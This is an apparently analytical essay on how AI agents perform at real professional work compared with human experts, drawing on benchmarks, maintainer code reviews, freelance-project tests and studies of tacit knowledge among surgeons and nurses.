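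METR's tasks, mostly in software and AI research, averaged 3.2 on a 16-point messiness scale, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks that take people the same time, the agents' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness.

If this pattern continued, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks with 3 messiness points would succeed at only about 17% of those with 12. That figure should not be taken literally, because it extrapolates from fairly tidy tasks to much messier ones. The agents also date from early 2025 or before. But agents had been improving at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks, so the gap on messy tasks seemed temporary, at least within the range that METR could test.

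### Code that passes tests but that nobody would accept

One of METR's 16 features is that a computer cannot fully score the task. In software, for example, programmers often use automatic tests to check whether code works, but a project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, also want it to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) compared automated tests with human review on 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR staff reviewed a sample of its work, they found nothing that a maintainer could have accepted unchanged. The code that passed typically lacked adequate tests of its own, and often had missing documentation or poor formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average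 to fix it, about a third of the time the whole task would take.

A larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a popular benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, scored by automatic tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI solutions. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

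METR also mixed in human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore compared AI approval rates with 68% instead of 100%. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's solutions, for example, the model's work would count as half as acceptable as the human work.

Both studies used models that are now old. Human programmers usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it, but the agents could not. METR therefore did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that automatic tests can miss much of what an experienced maintainer looks for, even in programming, where such tests are unusually good.

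### Paid freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in 23 fields including architecture, video and game development. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Evaluators then judge its work, instead of scoring it automatically, by whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's.

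The best agent, Manus, managed this on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Mazeika and colleagues also recorded what went wrong. The percentages for these problems add up to more than 100% because a project could have more than one.

| Problem with the agents' work in 2025 | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
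| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% |

Some of these failures, such as empty files and videos that stopped after a few seconds, had little to do with subtle expertise, because anyone who opened the files would notice the problem. The agents often could not check their own work properly, or did not. This gap should be temporary, because better tools and some practice using them would remove much of it. Poor quality, such as drawings made of a few simple shapes, is harder to diagnose, because the agent may have lacked either the skill to draw better or the judgement to see that the drawing was bad.

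Agents have improved quickly since then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, Fable 5.2's score would mean an increase from 6 acceptable results to about 99 in 13 months. The old breakdown of failures is therefore a poor guide to what the newest models get wrong.

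People may improve too, since freelancers can use the same AI tools and concentrate on what the tools do badly. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) bet that AI systems would extend their abilities faster than people extend their advantages over them. So far the index supports the claim that AI abilities are growing, but it cannot test whether people's advantages are growing too, because it uses a fixed set of freelancers' work from before the test.

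The index also leaves out projects, such as tutoring, in which the freelancer has to work with the client or a team. Many freelancers have clients who do not know what they want, but all 240 projects come with a finished brief.

### A research group's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly and gave them less complete instructions. The 11 tasks covered five areas: graphics, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each of the six models received about the same context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

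Staff graded the work against a rubric listing what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since models may be meeting the easier items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run, and GPT-6 Astra mistook its own low token limit for a finding.

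The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required them to pick up a pattern from examples. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one. The model's graph had so much information that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart. The model seems to have had trouble deciding what to leave out. Doctors develop a similar skill with long practice, as they learn which features of a skin disease to ignore.

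Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

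In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Relying on a first idea works well for the best chess players, but in research, somebody has often already published the first idea that comes to mind.

Models also ranked their own output above better work by humans. If an agent working alone cannot tell that a human's report is better than its own, more time will not help it much, because it cannot judge which draft to keep or what to change. This bias also makes it risky to have models grade their own work.

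Epoch's average can hide progress if Epoch drops tasks that models have solved. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a task that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If 11 tasks average 65%, adding a twelfth with a perfect score would raise the average to 68%.

### What researchers hand over to AI

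OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports on real work that staff delegate to agents. It estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, which could bias the result in either direction. They may keep back work they expect agents to fail at, but they may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

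Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The 79% is striking because monitoring is largely error detection. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of over sixty tasks in AI research, describes it as watching runs, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course. Training runs produce measurements constantly, and earlier runs show what those measurements should look like. Agents may therefore be much better at noticing errors when someone has already decided what to measure than in a new experiment of their own.

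Epoch made the list because forecasters tend to extend whatever trend is easiest to measure. It points out that adjusting a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion for success. Epoch also rated how far AI had automated each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (AI works with little or no human help). These ratings are subjective, but a list like this makes it obvious when a rising benchmark score reflects only a few parts of a job.

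Inventing a new method is one of the harder parts of professional work to test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which agents must invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The paper's technique lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's improvement, although they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

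These results are early and compare the agents with a single human idea. That idea is a high standard because it was published and worked, while most researchers' ideas do not work. The agents were also given the goal, so InnovationEval tests whether AI can find a new solution, but not whether it can find a problem worth solving, as the human researchers had.

### Getting easy questions right every time

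All these tests concern difficult work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are reliable on very simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are divided into 136 groups, each with an original question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, their average score fell to 86%.

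Even one wrong answer makes this second score drop sharply. Each model answered every question six times, and a question's score is the chance that four of those six answers, picked at random, are all correct. If *c* of the six are correct, the chance is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. With one wrong answer, this is 5/15, or one in three. The group's score is the product of its four question scores, so a model with 23 of its 24 answers right gets only 33%.

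GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. It got 97.8% of single answers right, which would have produced a score of only about 70% if its errors had been spread randomly across questions. It scored higher because it nearly always failed the same few questions and reliably answered the rest, so asking it again rarely helps. Other models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, questions that a model always failed accounted for only about half of the shortfall.

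The study does not show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people answered each original question once, and they were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. The choice of questions favoured people, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly and at least three of the four people had solved. Nobody asked the same person the same question repeatedly, and Goldberg's psychologists showed that professionals can be inconsistent too, so a fair comparison would have to measure the consistency of both people and models.

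Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly because the models misjudged positions or miscounted objects. People were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on mathematical ones, and the models were the other way round. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less on visual questions than on mathematical ones. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

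This matters for professions that depend on looking, because reasoning about an image is of little use if the model has misread it. However, tests with everyday pictures do not measure how well AI reads X-rays, and developers can train specialised systems for that task.

In 8% of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the standard answer to a familiar puzzle that had been changed. Collins and Thorne found the same weakness with their altered version of the Monty Hall problem. This weakness is especially worrying for professional work, because experts earn much of their money from unusual cases that look ordinary.

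### What the tests cover

Professional work combines many abilities, and no single test measures more than a few of them.

| Part of professional work | Tests that cover it | How AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Microsoft's diagnosis test; diagnosis from emergency records | Better than individual physicians when the findings are in writing |
| Choosing what to examine | Microsoft's diagnosis test | Very good at requesting tests; little evidence on cues that nobody has asked about |
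| Error detection | BrokenMath; MEDEC; OpenAI's figures on monitoring | Good where measurements and expectations exist; often poor at finding faults in its own work |
| Problem framing | Epoch's research tasks; InnovationEval, in part | Weak; models reuse existing ideas |
| Judgement of quality | Maintainers' reviews; Remote Labor Index; Epoch's work tests | Improving fast, but below the employee standard at Epoch |
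| Consistency | Humanity's First Exam | 86% for the best five models; no comparable figure for people |
| Finding the context | GDPval with shortened instructions; Epoch's work tests | Worse than when someone supplies it |
| Physical skill | None of these tests | Not measured |
| Dealing with people | Almost none; GDPval and the Remote Labor Index exclude it | Hardly measured |

The work in the last two rows makes up a large part of many jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the newest models "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he points out that this standard excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the tasks they involve. For example, a test that starts with the facts of a case and ends with a written brief does not measure how well a lawyer can persuade a frightened client to settle.

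In the table, AI generally does best where someone has written down the relevant facts, and worse where it has to decide what matters. This fits the research on expertise, but part of the pattern comes from how people build tests. They look for tasks that current models fail and lose interest in tasks that models have mastered, as Epoch did with its basic chart. A collection of recent tests will therefore make AI look worse than a random sample of professional work would.

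People can also keep an advantage when a test leaves nothing out. Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, has fixed rules and an obvious goal. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. But at the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game already supplies the problem, the context and the standard, so the models can close that gap only by playing better. Their recent progress suggests that they could do so quickly.

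### Are the instructions or the graders to blame?

Low scores could reflect poor instructions instead of poor models. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version, a 15-week website with tests, was accurate but joyless. After he complained, the model produced a childish game that involved ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. The AI fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick described it, but it had noticed none of them itself. He was not sure whether to blame the model's judgement, his own instructions or a difference in taste.

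The objection is partly right. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened its instructions, and some of Epoch's tasks would presumably have gone better with longer ones. But writing longer instructions takes much of the expertise that the test is supposed to measure. A client hires a designer partly to avoid explaining what makes a chart clear. In Collins's terms, the missing instructions are often relational tacit knowledge. These gaps should close where people write more of this knowledge down or models learn to ask for it.

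Most of these tests do not let a model ask questions, which is a better reason to distrust the scores. A new employee who is unsure what a graphic is for will ask a colleague, then show them a draft. Epoch's models had one attempt and no help. Epoch's designer had probably made many charts for the same colleagues, so the comparison mixes design skill with knowledge of one workplace. Epoch could separate the two by giving outside designers the same examples and grading their charts blind alongside the models'. It could then give both groups one round of comments and compare how much they improve.

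Graders can also be too strict, or disagree with each other. In GDPval, two human experts who judged the same pair of answers agreed only 71% of the time. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human code that their projects had already accepted, so comparing AI with a perfect score would have exaggerated its faults. Epoch's employee standard also needs to be checked against human work, because its staff do not report how often a colleague's first draft gets 100%.

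Strict grading doesn't explain some of the other results well. Kelly and colleagues had a second AI model review the answers marked wrong in Humanity's First Exam, and it flagged only 3% as possibly right. They counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 67% to 63% but made little difference to most models' scores. Strict grading at Epoch also wouldn't explain why Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra when the two tie on ordinary benchmarks. The gap must reflect either an ability that the benchmarks miss or chance differences between a small number of tasks. Epoch could find out which by running each model several times on more tasks.

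## Can a machine learn what experts cannot put into words?

Giving an AI system longer instructions helps only if experts can say what the instructions should contain. The builders of expert systems also relied on experts to put their knowledge into words, and this reliance was one of the main reasons the field stalled in the late 1980s.

### The bottleneck

An expert system applied if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to choose antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 test, outside specialists judged recommendations without knowing which came from the program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for individual members of Stanford's faculty.

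Getting the rules was the slow part. An interviewer asked a specialist how to handle a type of case, turned the answers into rules and ran the program. The specialist then explained what it had got wrong, and they repeated the process. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck.

Specialists sometimes described a method they did not use. Paul Johnson, one of the researchers behind the Minnesota study of heart cases, wrote in 1983 about a physician whose teaching did not match the way he diagnosed patients. The physician said he didn't know how he made a diagnosis but needed something to teach, so he invented methods that seemed plausible.

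Expert systems were also hard to maintain. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and staff had to change about half of them every year as the products changed. They would have had to keep updating the rules even if experts could have stated every one perfectly.

### How much do experts leave out?

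Surgeons often teach by talking while they operate, so researchers can compare what they say with what they do. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer later went through each video with the surgeon and asked about the decisions the surgeon had made. The researchers used these interviews to make one checklist of 26 steps and another of decisions, then checked how many of the steps and decisions the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

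The most thorough surgeon had explained how to do 50% of the steps and described 43% of the decisions. The second had explained 30% of the steps and described 25% of the decisions, and the third had explained 26% and described 38%. Their department considered all three outstanding teachers.

Some of these omissions have nothing to do with tacit knowledge. A surgeon might leave out getting the patient's consent or checking that the equipment works because these steps seem obvious. The missing decisions are more interesting because they include how hard to push the instrument without hurting the patient, which a beginner badly needs to know.

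*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study of an emergency procedure, cutting through the front of the neck to open an airway. While teaching it, three surgeons left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews, they described an average of 44% of all the steps without help and 66% with prompting. The researchers knew about the missing third partly because they had interviewed three more surgeons.

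Surgeons seem to leave out fewer steps when they describe simpler skills. For basic surgical skills, Yeung, McMillan and colleagues found that each of three surgeons omitted 27% to 40% of the steps on average. But they omitted different steps, so only 30% to 48% of the steps appeared in all three surgeons' descriptions.

Interviewing several experts can therefore recover many of the steps that any one of them leaves out. If each expert independently leaves out a share *q* of the steps, *n* experts together miss *q*ⁿ. Three experts who each omit a third will miss about 4%, while three who each omit 70% will miss about 34%. If every expert leaves out the same step, interviewing more of them will not recover it. That step will never reach the checklist either, so these studies cannot measure how much knowledge no surgeon can state.

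*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) reports that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of the important decisions when they teach. The surgical studies give similar figures, but each included only three surgeons, so a precise percentage means little. A safer conclusion is that good teachers can leave out a great deal even when they are trying to be thorough.

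The knowledge recovered in the interviews does seem to help learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and trainee surgeons to an ordinary lesson on the airway procedure or one based on interviews with six surgeons. When the learners performed the procedure on a model, the ordinary-lesson group averaged 15.14 out of 19 and the interview-based group 17.75. The groups did about equally well on a written test, so the benefit appeared mainly in performing the procedure. But one of the interviewed surgeons taught the interview-based group, and may just have been a better teacher.

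This kind of interviewing is slow. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on colonoscopy alone. A hospital can spend that long on one important procedure, but nobody could do it for the whole of medicine.

### What the neonatal nurses knew

The best evidence for interviewing experts patiently comes from Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study of neonatal nurses, who at first could not say how they recognised infections so early. Zehnder and colleagues report that 36% of the cues the nurses used to identify infections correctly were missing from the medical literature and training materials. They included poor muscle tone, swelling and what the nurses called "sick eyes". Educators added the new cues to textbooks and training materials, and Kahneman and Klein say that the resulting programme spread widely among nurses.

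A companion study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), shows how the interviews worked. Militello interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals, for up to two hours each, about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that killed 20% to 40% of the babies who developed it. The nurses described a case they had suspected correctly, then any in which they had been wrong or had missed the early signs. Militello built a timeline of each case and marked every point at which the nurse's view of the baby changed, 117 in all.

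Nursing textbooks listed the signs of the disease but often did not say which came early. The early signs are also ambiguous. A slightly swollen belly, for example, is common in premature babies without the disease. When experienced nurses saw such a sign, they looked in the baby's chart for a harmless explanation. One or two early bowel signs made them suspicious, and they watched for more. If two or more bowel signs appeared along with signs of infection, such as a change in colour, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge.

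This is close to a rule that someone could have put into an expert system. But Militello's list also included the "look of the infant", from which a new nurse would learn where to look but not what to look for. "Sick eyes" has the same problem. In the interviews, the nurses described part of what they knew and only named the rest. A collection of photographs might teach the rest better than a longer description.

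Militello was surprised that the less experienced nurses assessed babies in much the same way as the veterans. They had all been nurses for at least two years, which may be long enough to learn the skill. The comparison is weak because this group had only five nurses, but it is a reason not to assume that knowledge takes a decade to acquire just because it is hard to explain.

### Learning from what experts do

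A machine can avoid the bottleneck by learning from experts' behaviour instead of their explanations. Goldberg fitted his formulas to psychologists' ratings, and language models can learn from whole conversations.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used transcripts of online maths tutoring in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and one written later by an expert teacher. They gave 320 of these transcripts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and asked it to write out how the experts think. Other researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about the same task and summarised their method in three steps: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is meant to achieve.

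The experiment had five conditions. People or models received the experts' three steps, one of three sets of guidance that GPT-4o had written, or no guidance at all. GPT-4o first used each version to reply to mistakes in 122 new conversations. Then 456 people who had never tutored maths each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o graded every reply from 0 to 10.

| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points behind experts |
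|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| The experts' own three steps | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, without seeing transcripts | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from transcripts, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's, from transcripts, in any form | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The guidance that GPT-4o drew freely from the transcripts was the most effective. The model's replies scored 0.246 points higher with it than with the experts' own guidance, and the novices' replies scored 0.517 points higher. Novices who read GPT-4o's guidance scored about the same as the expert teachers.

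GPT-4o graded replies based on its own guidance, so it may have favoured them. Cho and colleagues got similar results when xAI's Grok did the grading, so favouritism is probably not the main explanation. They also asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate 40 of the replies. The tutors' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4o's on how caring a reply was, but only 0.54 on how useful it was. GPT-4o's grades were therefore less trustworthy on usefulness, which probably matters more than caring to a pupil who is stuck.

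The novices' advantage was also mostly in caring, where the gap between the two kinds of guidance was 0.818 points, and there was no significant difference in usefulness. GPT-4o's guidance was to start by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies opened with something like "Good try". The experts' guidance included encouragement only as one of many options. Expert teachers surely know that children need encouragement and could have said so. The novices may have done better because they had clear instructions, regardless of who wrote them.

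Cho and colleagues also tried general tips from a college's website for tutors. GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with these tips as with the guidance from the transcripts, so it is hard to argue that the transcripts helped mainly by supplying knowledge nobody had written down. But the guidance from the transcripts produced more useful replies, by 0.40 points, which is the better evidence that GPT-4o had learned something specific about teaching maths.

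Nobody measured whether pupils learned more, and elementary maths is an easy subject for studying tutoring. The result also depended on using a good enough model. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the experts' own guidance worked better.

### Results from a real workplace

Unlike the tutoring study, a study of customer service measured outcomes. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant's developers had trained it on earlier conversations, with information about which had gone well and which agents were best.

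With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

This is what we would expect if the assistant had learned much of what the best agents did. Nobody had to ask them to explain it. The other agents seem to have learned some of it too, since they kept part of their improvement during outages, when the assistant was unavailable.

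Customer support by text chat is close to an ideal case for this kind of learning, though. The model gets the same text the agent reads, and the company soon knows whether the problem is solved.

### Grandmasters learn from a machine

People can also learn from a machine that cannot explain its moves. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that distinguished positions where AlphaZero favoured a particular plan. They kept the patterns that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games.

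Four top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and tried some new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles. The researchers gave them examples without describing the idea in words.

Four people are too few to show how well the method works, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The search inside the network is the more promising part for professional work. If a model learned from photographs to recognise "sick eyes", researchers could search it for the features it uses and perhaps show nurses what they had been seeing.

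### A machine that watches the nurses

CONCERN, a hospital warning system, uses nurses' knowledge without identifying what that knowledge is. Nurses tend to check more often on patients they are worried about. The system produces an hourly risk score from how often and when nurses record their assessments, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

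Nurses need this help because colleagues may not act on a feeling. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* notes that nurses can find it hard to explain or justify a worry based on subtle signs, especially when the patient's vital signs have not changed. On paper charts, nurses could circle a number in red. They now write some of their concerns in the electronic record, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* says that people rarely read these comments.

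A trial published in 2025 tested CONCERN in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units that used it, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. The researchers randomly assigned whole units to use the system or not, so this is much stronger evidence than the tutoring experiment.

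CONCERN does not show that a machine can replace nurses' judgement, because it detects that a nurse is worried but not what she saw. If a hospital cut the number of nurses and relied on the score to identify patients in danger, the remaining nurses would have less time for the extra checks that produce the score. Their charting could also change for other reasons, such as a new rule about how often to record blood pressure, and the developers would then have to adjust the system.

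### What AI companies pay experts to do

Where no suitable record of expert work exists, AI companies pay professionals to create one. In October 2025 Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, said it was paying those experts more than $1.5 million a day. Bloomberg reported the same month that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models.

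The simplest thing to buy from an expert is a worked example. A banker builds a financial model, and the AI learns to produce something similar. This captures choices the banker would never think to mention, such as what to leave out. But the finished spreadsheet does not show what the banker tried and rejected, and Tsui suspected that this is why AI models are poor at correcting themselves.

Experts can also compare two answers and say which is better, without having to say why. Developers use these choices to train a second model, which gives each answer a score. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the chance that the expert prefers the first answer is

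P = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. The training program adjusts the scores to fit the expert's choices as well as possible, and developers can then use the scores in reinforcement learning. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 such choices by a person to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. It would be very hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two looks better.

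Experts have to do more when they write a rubric. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 medical benchmark, has 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations. Developers can also use such criteria to score a model's attempts during training. Doing so brings back part of the old bottleneck, because an expert has to put each criterion into words, and the model gets no reward for meeting one that the expert forgot. Writing these criteria is still easier than writing general rules, because a physician looking at a particular conversation has something to react to, much like a nurse remembering a particular baby.

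Professionals also design practice tasks with a way to check the result. For example, an accountant might hide an error in a set of accounts. The accountant has to say where the error is but doesn't have to explain how to find it, and the model may discover a method that no accountant uses. This approach suits work where success is easy to check, but it helps much less when accountants disagree about whether the accounts are misleading.

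### What the record leaves out

Worked examples teach a model what an expert did, but the model also needs to know what the expert was responding to. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 babies with identical measurements. A nurse called a doctor for ten of them because their skin looked grey, but nobody recorded the colour. A model can learn from these records that about 10% of such babies need a doctor, but it cannot tell which ones. A million more such records would only make the 10% estimate more precise, but a photograph of each baby could allow the model to identify the ones who need a doctor.

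The tutoring study could not reveal this difficulty because the expert teachers and GPT-4o read the same transcripts. Customer-support agents also have little information that the software lacks. In both cases, researchers had a nearly complete record of the cues as well as the behaviour, which is unusual in professional work.

Records can also misrepresent what an expert did. *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* studied nurses deciding whether to call for help when a patient's condition got worse. Some gathered more information first but rarely documented their reasoning. On paper, they had broken the hospital's protocol. A model trained on these records could not distinguish a nurse who had a good reason to wait from one who had failed to act.

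Some researchers think that this unrecorded knowledge accounts for much of professional success. Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* bases its case on a review of 102 randomised trials of programmes that help people find work, such as training courses and wage subsidies. The results varied enormously, and among the training programmes, recorded factors such as design and local conditions explained only about 30% of the variation. Brookings suggests that part of the rest comes from the skill of the people who ran the programmes, which is hard to pass on in writing.

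The unexplained 70% is only an upper limit on how much of the variation comes from the staff's skill. Even if every programme had worked equally well, the trials would have given different results by chance. If chance accounts for half of the total variation, only 20% is left for the staff's skill and everything else the researchers did not record. A better test would assign different staff to the same programme and measure how much the results depend on who ran it.

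The studies of nurses and surgeons provide stronger evidence. Surgeons trying to be thorough still fail to mention many of their decisions, and the checklists cannot include anything that no surgeon can state. Nurses do not record everything they notice, and sometimes do not record why they acted. If most professional work is like this, AI's success with text conversations is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere, and adding more of the same text will not help much.

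But the customer-support assistant learned from the best agents without their explanations, so Brookings goes too far in arguing that people must put tacit knowledge into words before AI can learn it. A model needs a record of the cues, the expert's response and preferably the outcome. Many of these gaps are therefore temporary, like the one with the spongy roof, although some will last for years because recording patients or clients is expensive or invades their privacy.

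Brookings also warns that if organisations give AI the routine work on which people used to learn, fewer people will develop the experience that this knowledge comes from. Better records would not prevent this loss, which would leave AI companies with fewer experts to learn from and a system like CONCERN with fewer nurses who know when to worry about a patient.

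## How much does learning on the job matter?

A nurse who moves to another hospital keeps her general skill, such as recognising a sick baby, but she has to learn again which doctor to call at night and which written rules the staff ignore. What she knew about the people, history, exceptions and unwritten standards of her old workplace is mostly useless in the new one. Much of this knowledge is what Collins calls relational, since colleagues could explain it if she asked.

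A language model brings a lot of general skill to any workplace. But developers usually stop changing its weights once they release it, so unless someone adds a form of memory, it retains nothing it learns about the job from one conversation to the next.

### Maintainers and contractors

In software, knowing the project can make a developer much faster. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR compared how long maintainers and outside contractors needed to fix five recent problems in one of METR's own code projects. Three fixes took a maintainer 5 minutes each, while contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before the project could use it.

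METR has times for both groups on only these four fixes. The contractors also lacked some general knowledge, since they sometimes had to look up a tool or statistical method that the project used. The AI models in the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had knowledge of the tools but struggled with the amount of context in a real project. They failed all 30 attempts at one of the 5-minute fixes, which involved writing simple comments in ten files.

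METR measures AI mainly against people like the contractors. Its best-known statistic, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, usually measured by how long the task takes people who are new to it. o1's time horizon was about 39 minutes. Contractors typically took about 12 times as long as maintainers on the four fixes, so 39 minutes of a contractor's work might take a maintainer only 3 minutes. This conversion applies only to work that depends heavily on knowing the project, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little context.

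Much professional work depends on learning on the job. The developers METR recruited for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 changes to the code.

Time horizons had been doubling about every 218 days, and at that rate AI would make up the factor of 12 in a little over two years. This assumes that AI gets better at absorbing a project's context as quickly as it gets better at everything else.

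### The employee after six months

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thought absorbing context would take much longer. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks and still hired people. His editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what the audience liked and what excited him, but a model did not improve after the first day.

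Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A user can teach a model only by writing better instructions, and some skills can't be taught that way. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play until the first mistake, then sending them away and writing notes for the next student. However good the notes become, no student will play well from them. A model might therefore match a new employee but fall far behind the same employee six months later.

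He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and channel as well as a person would. He expected less than a quarter of office jobs to disappear if AI progress stopped in 2025.

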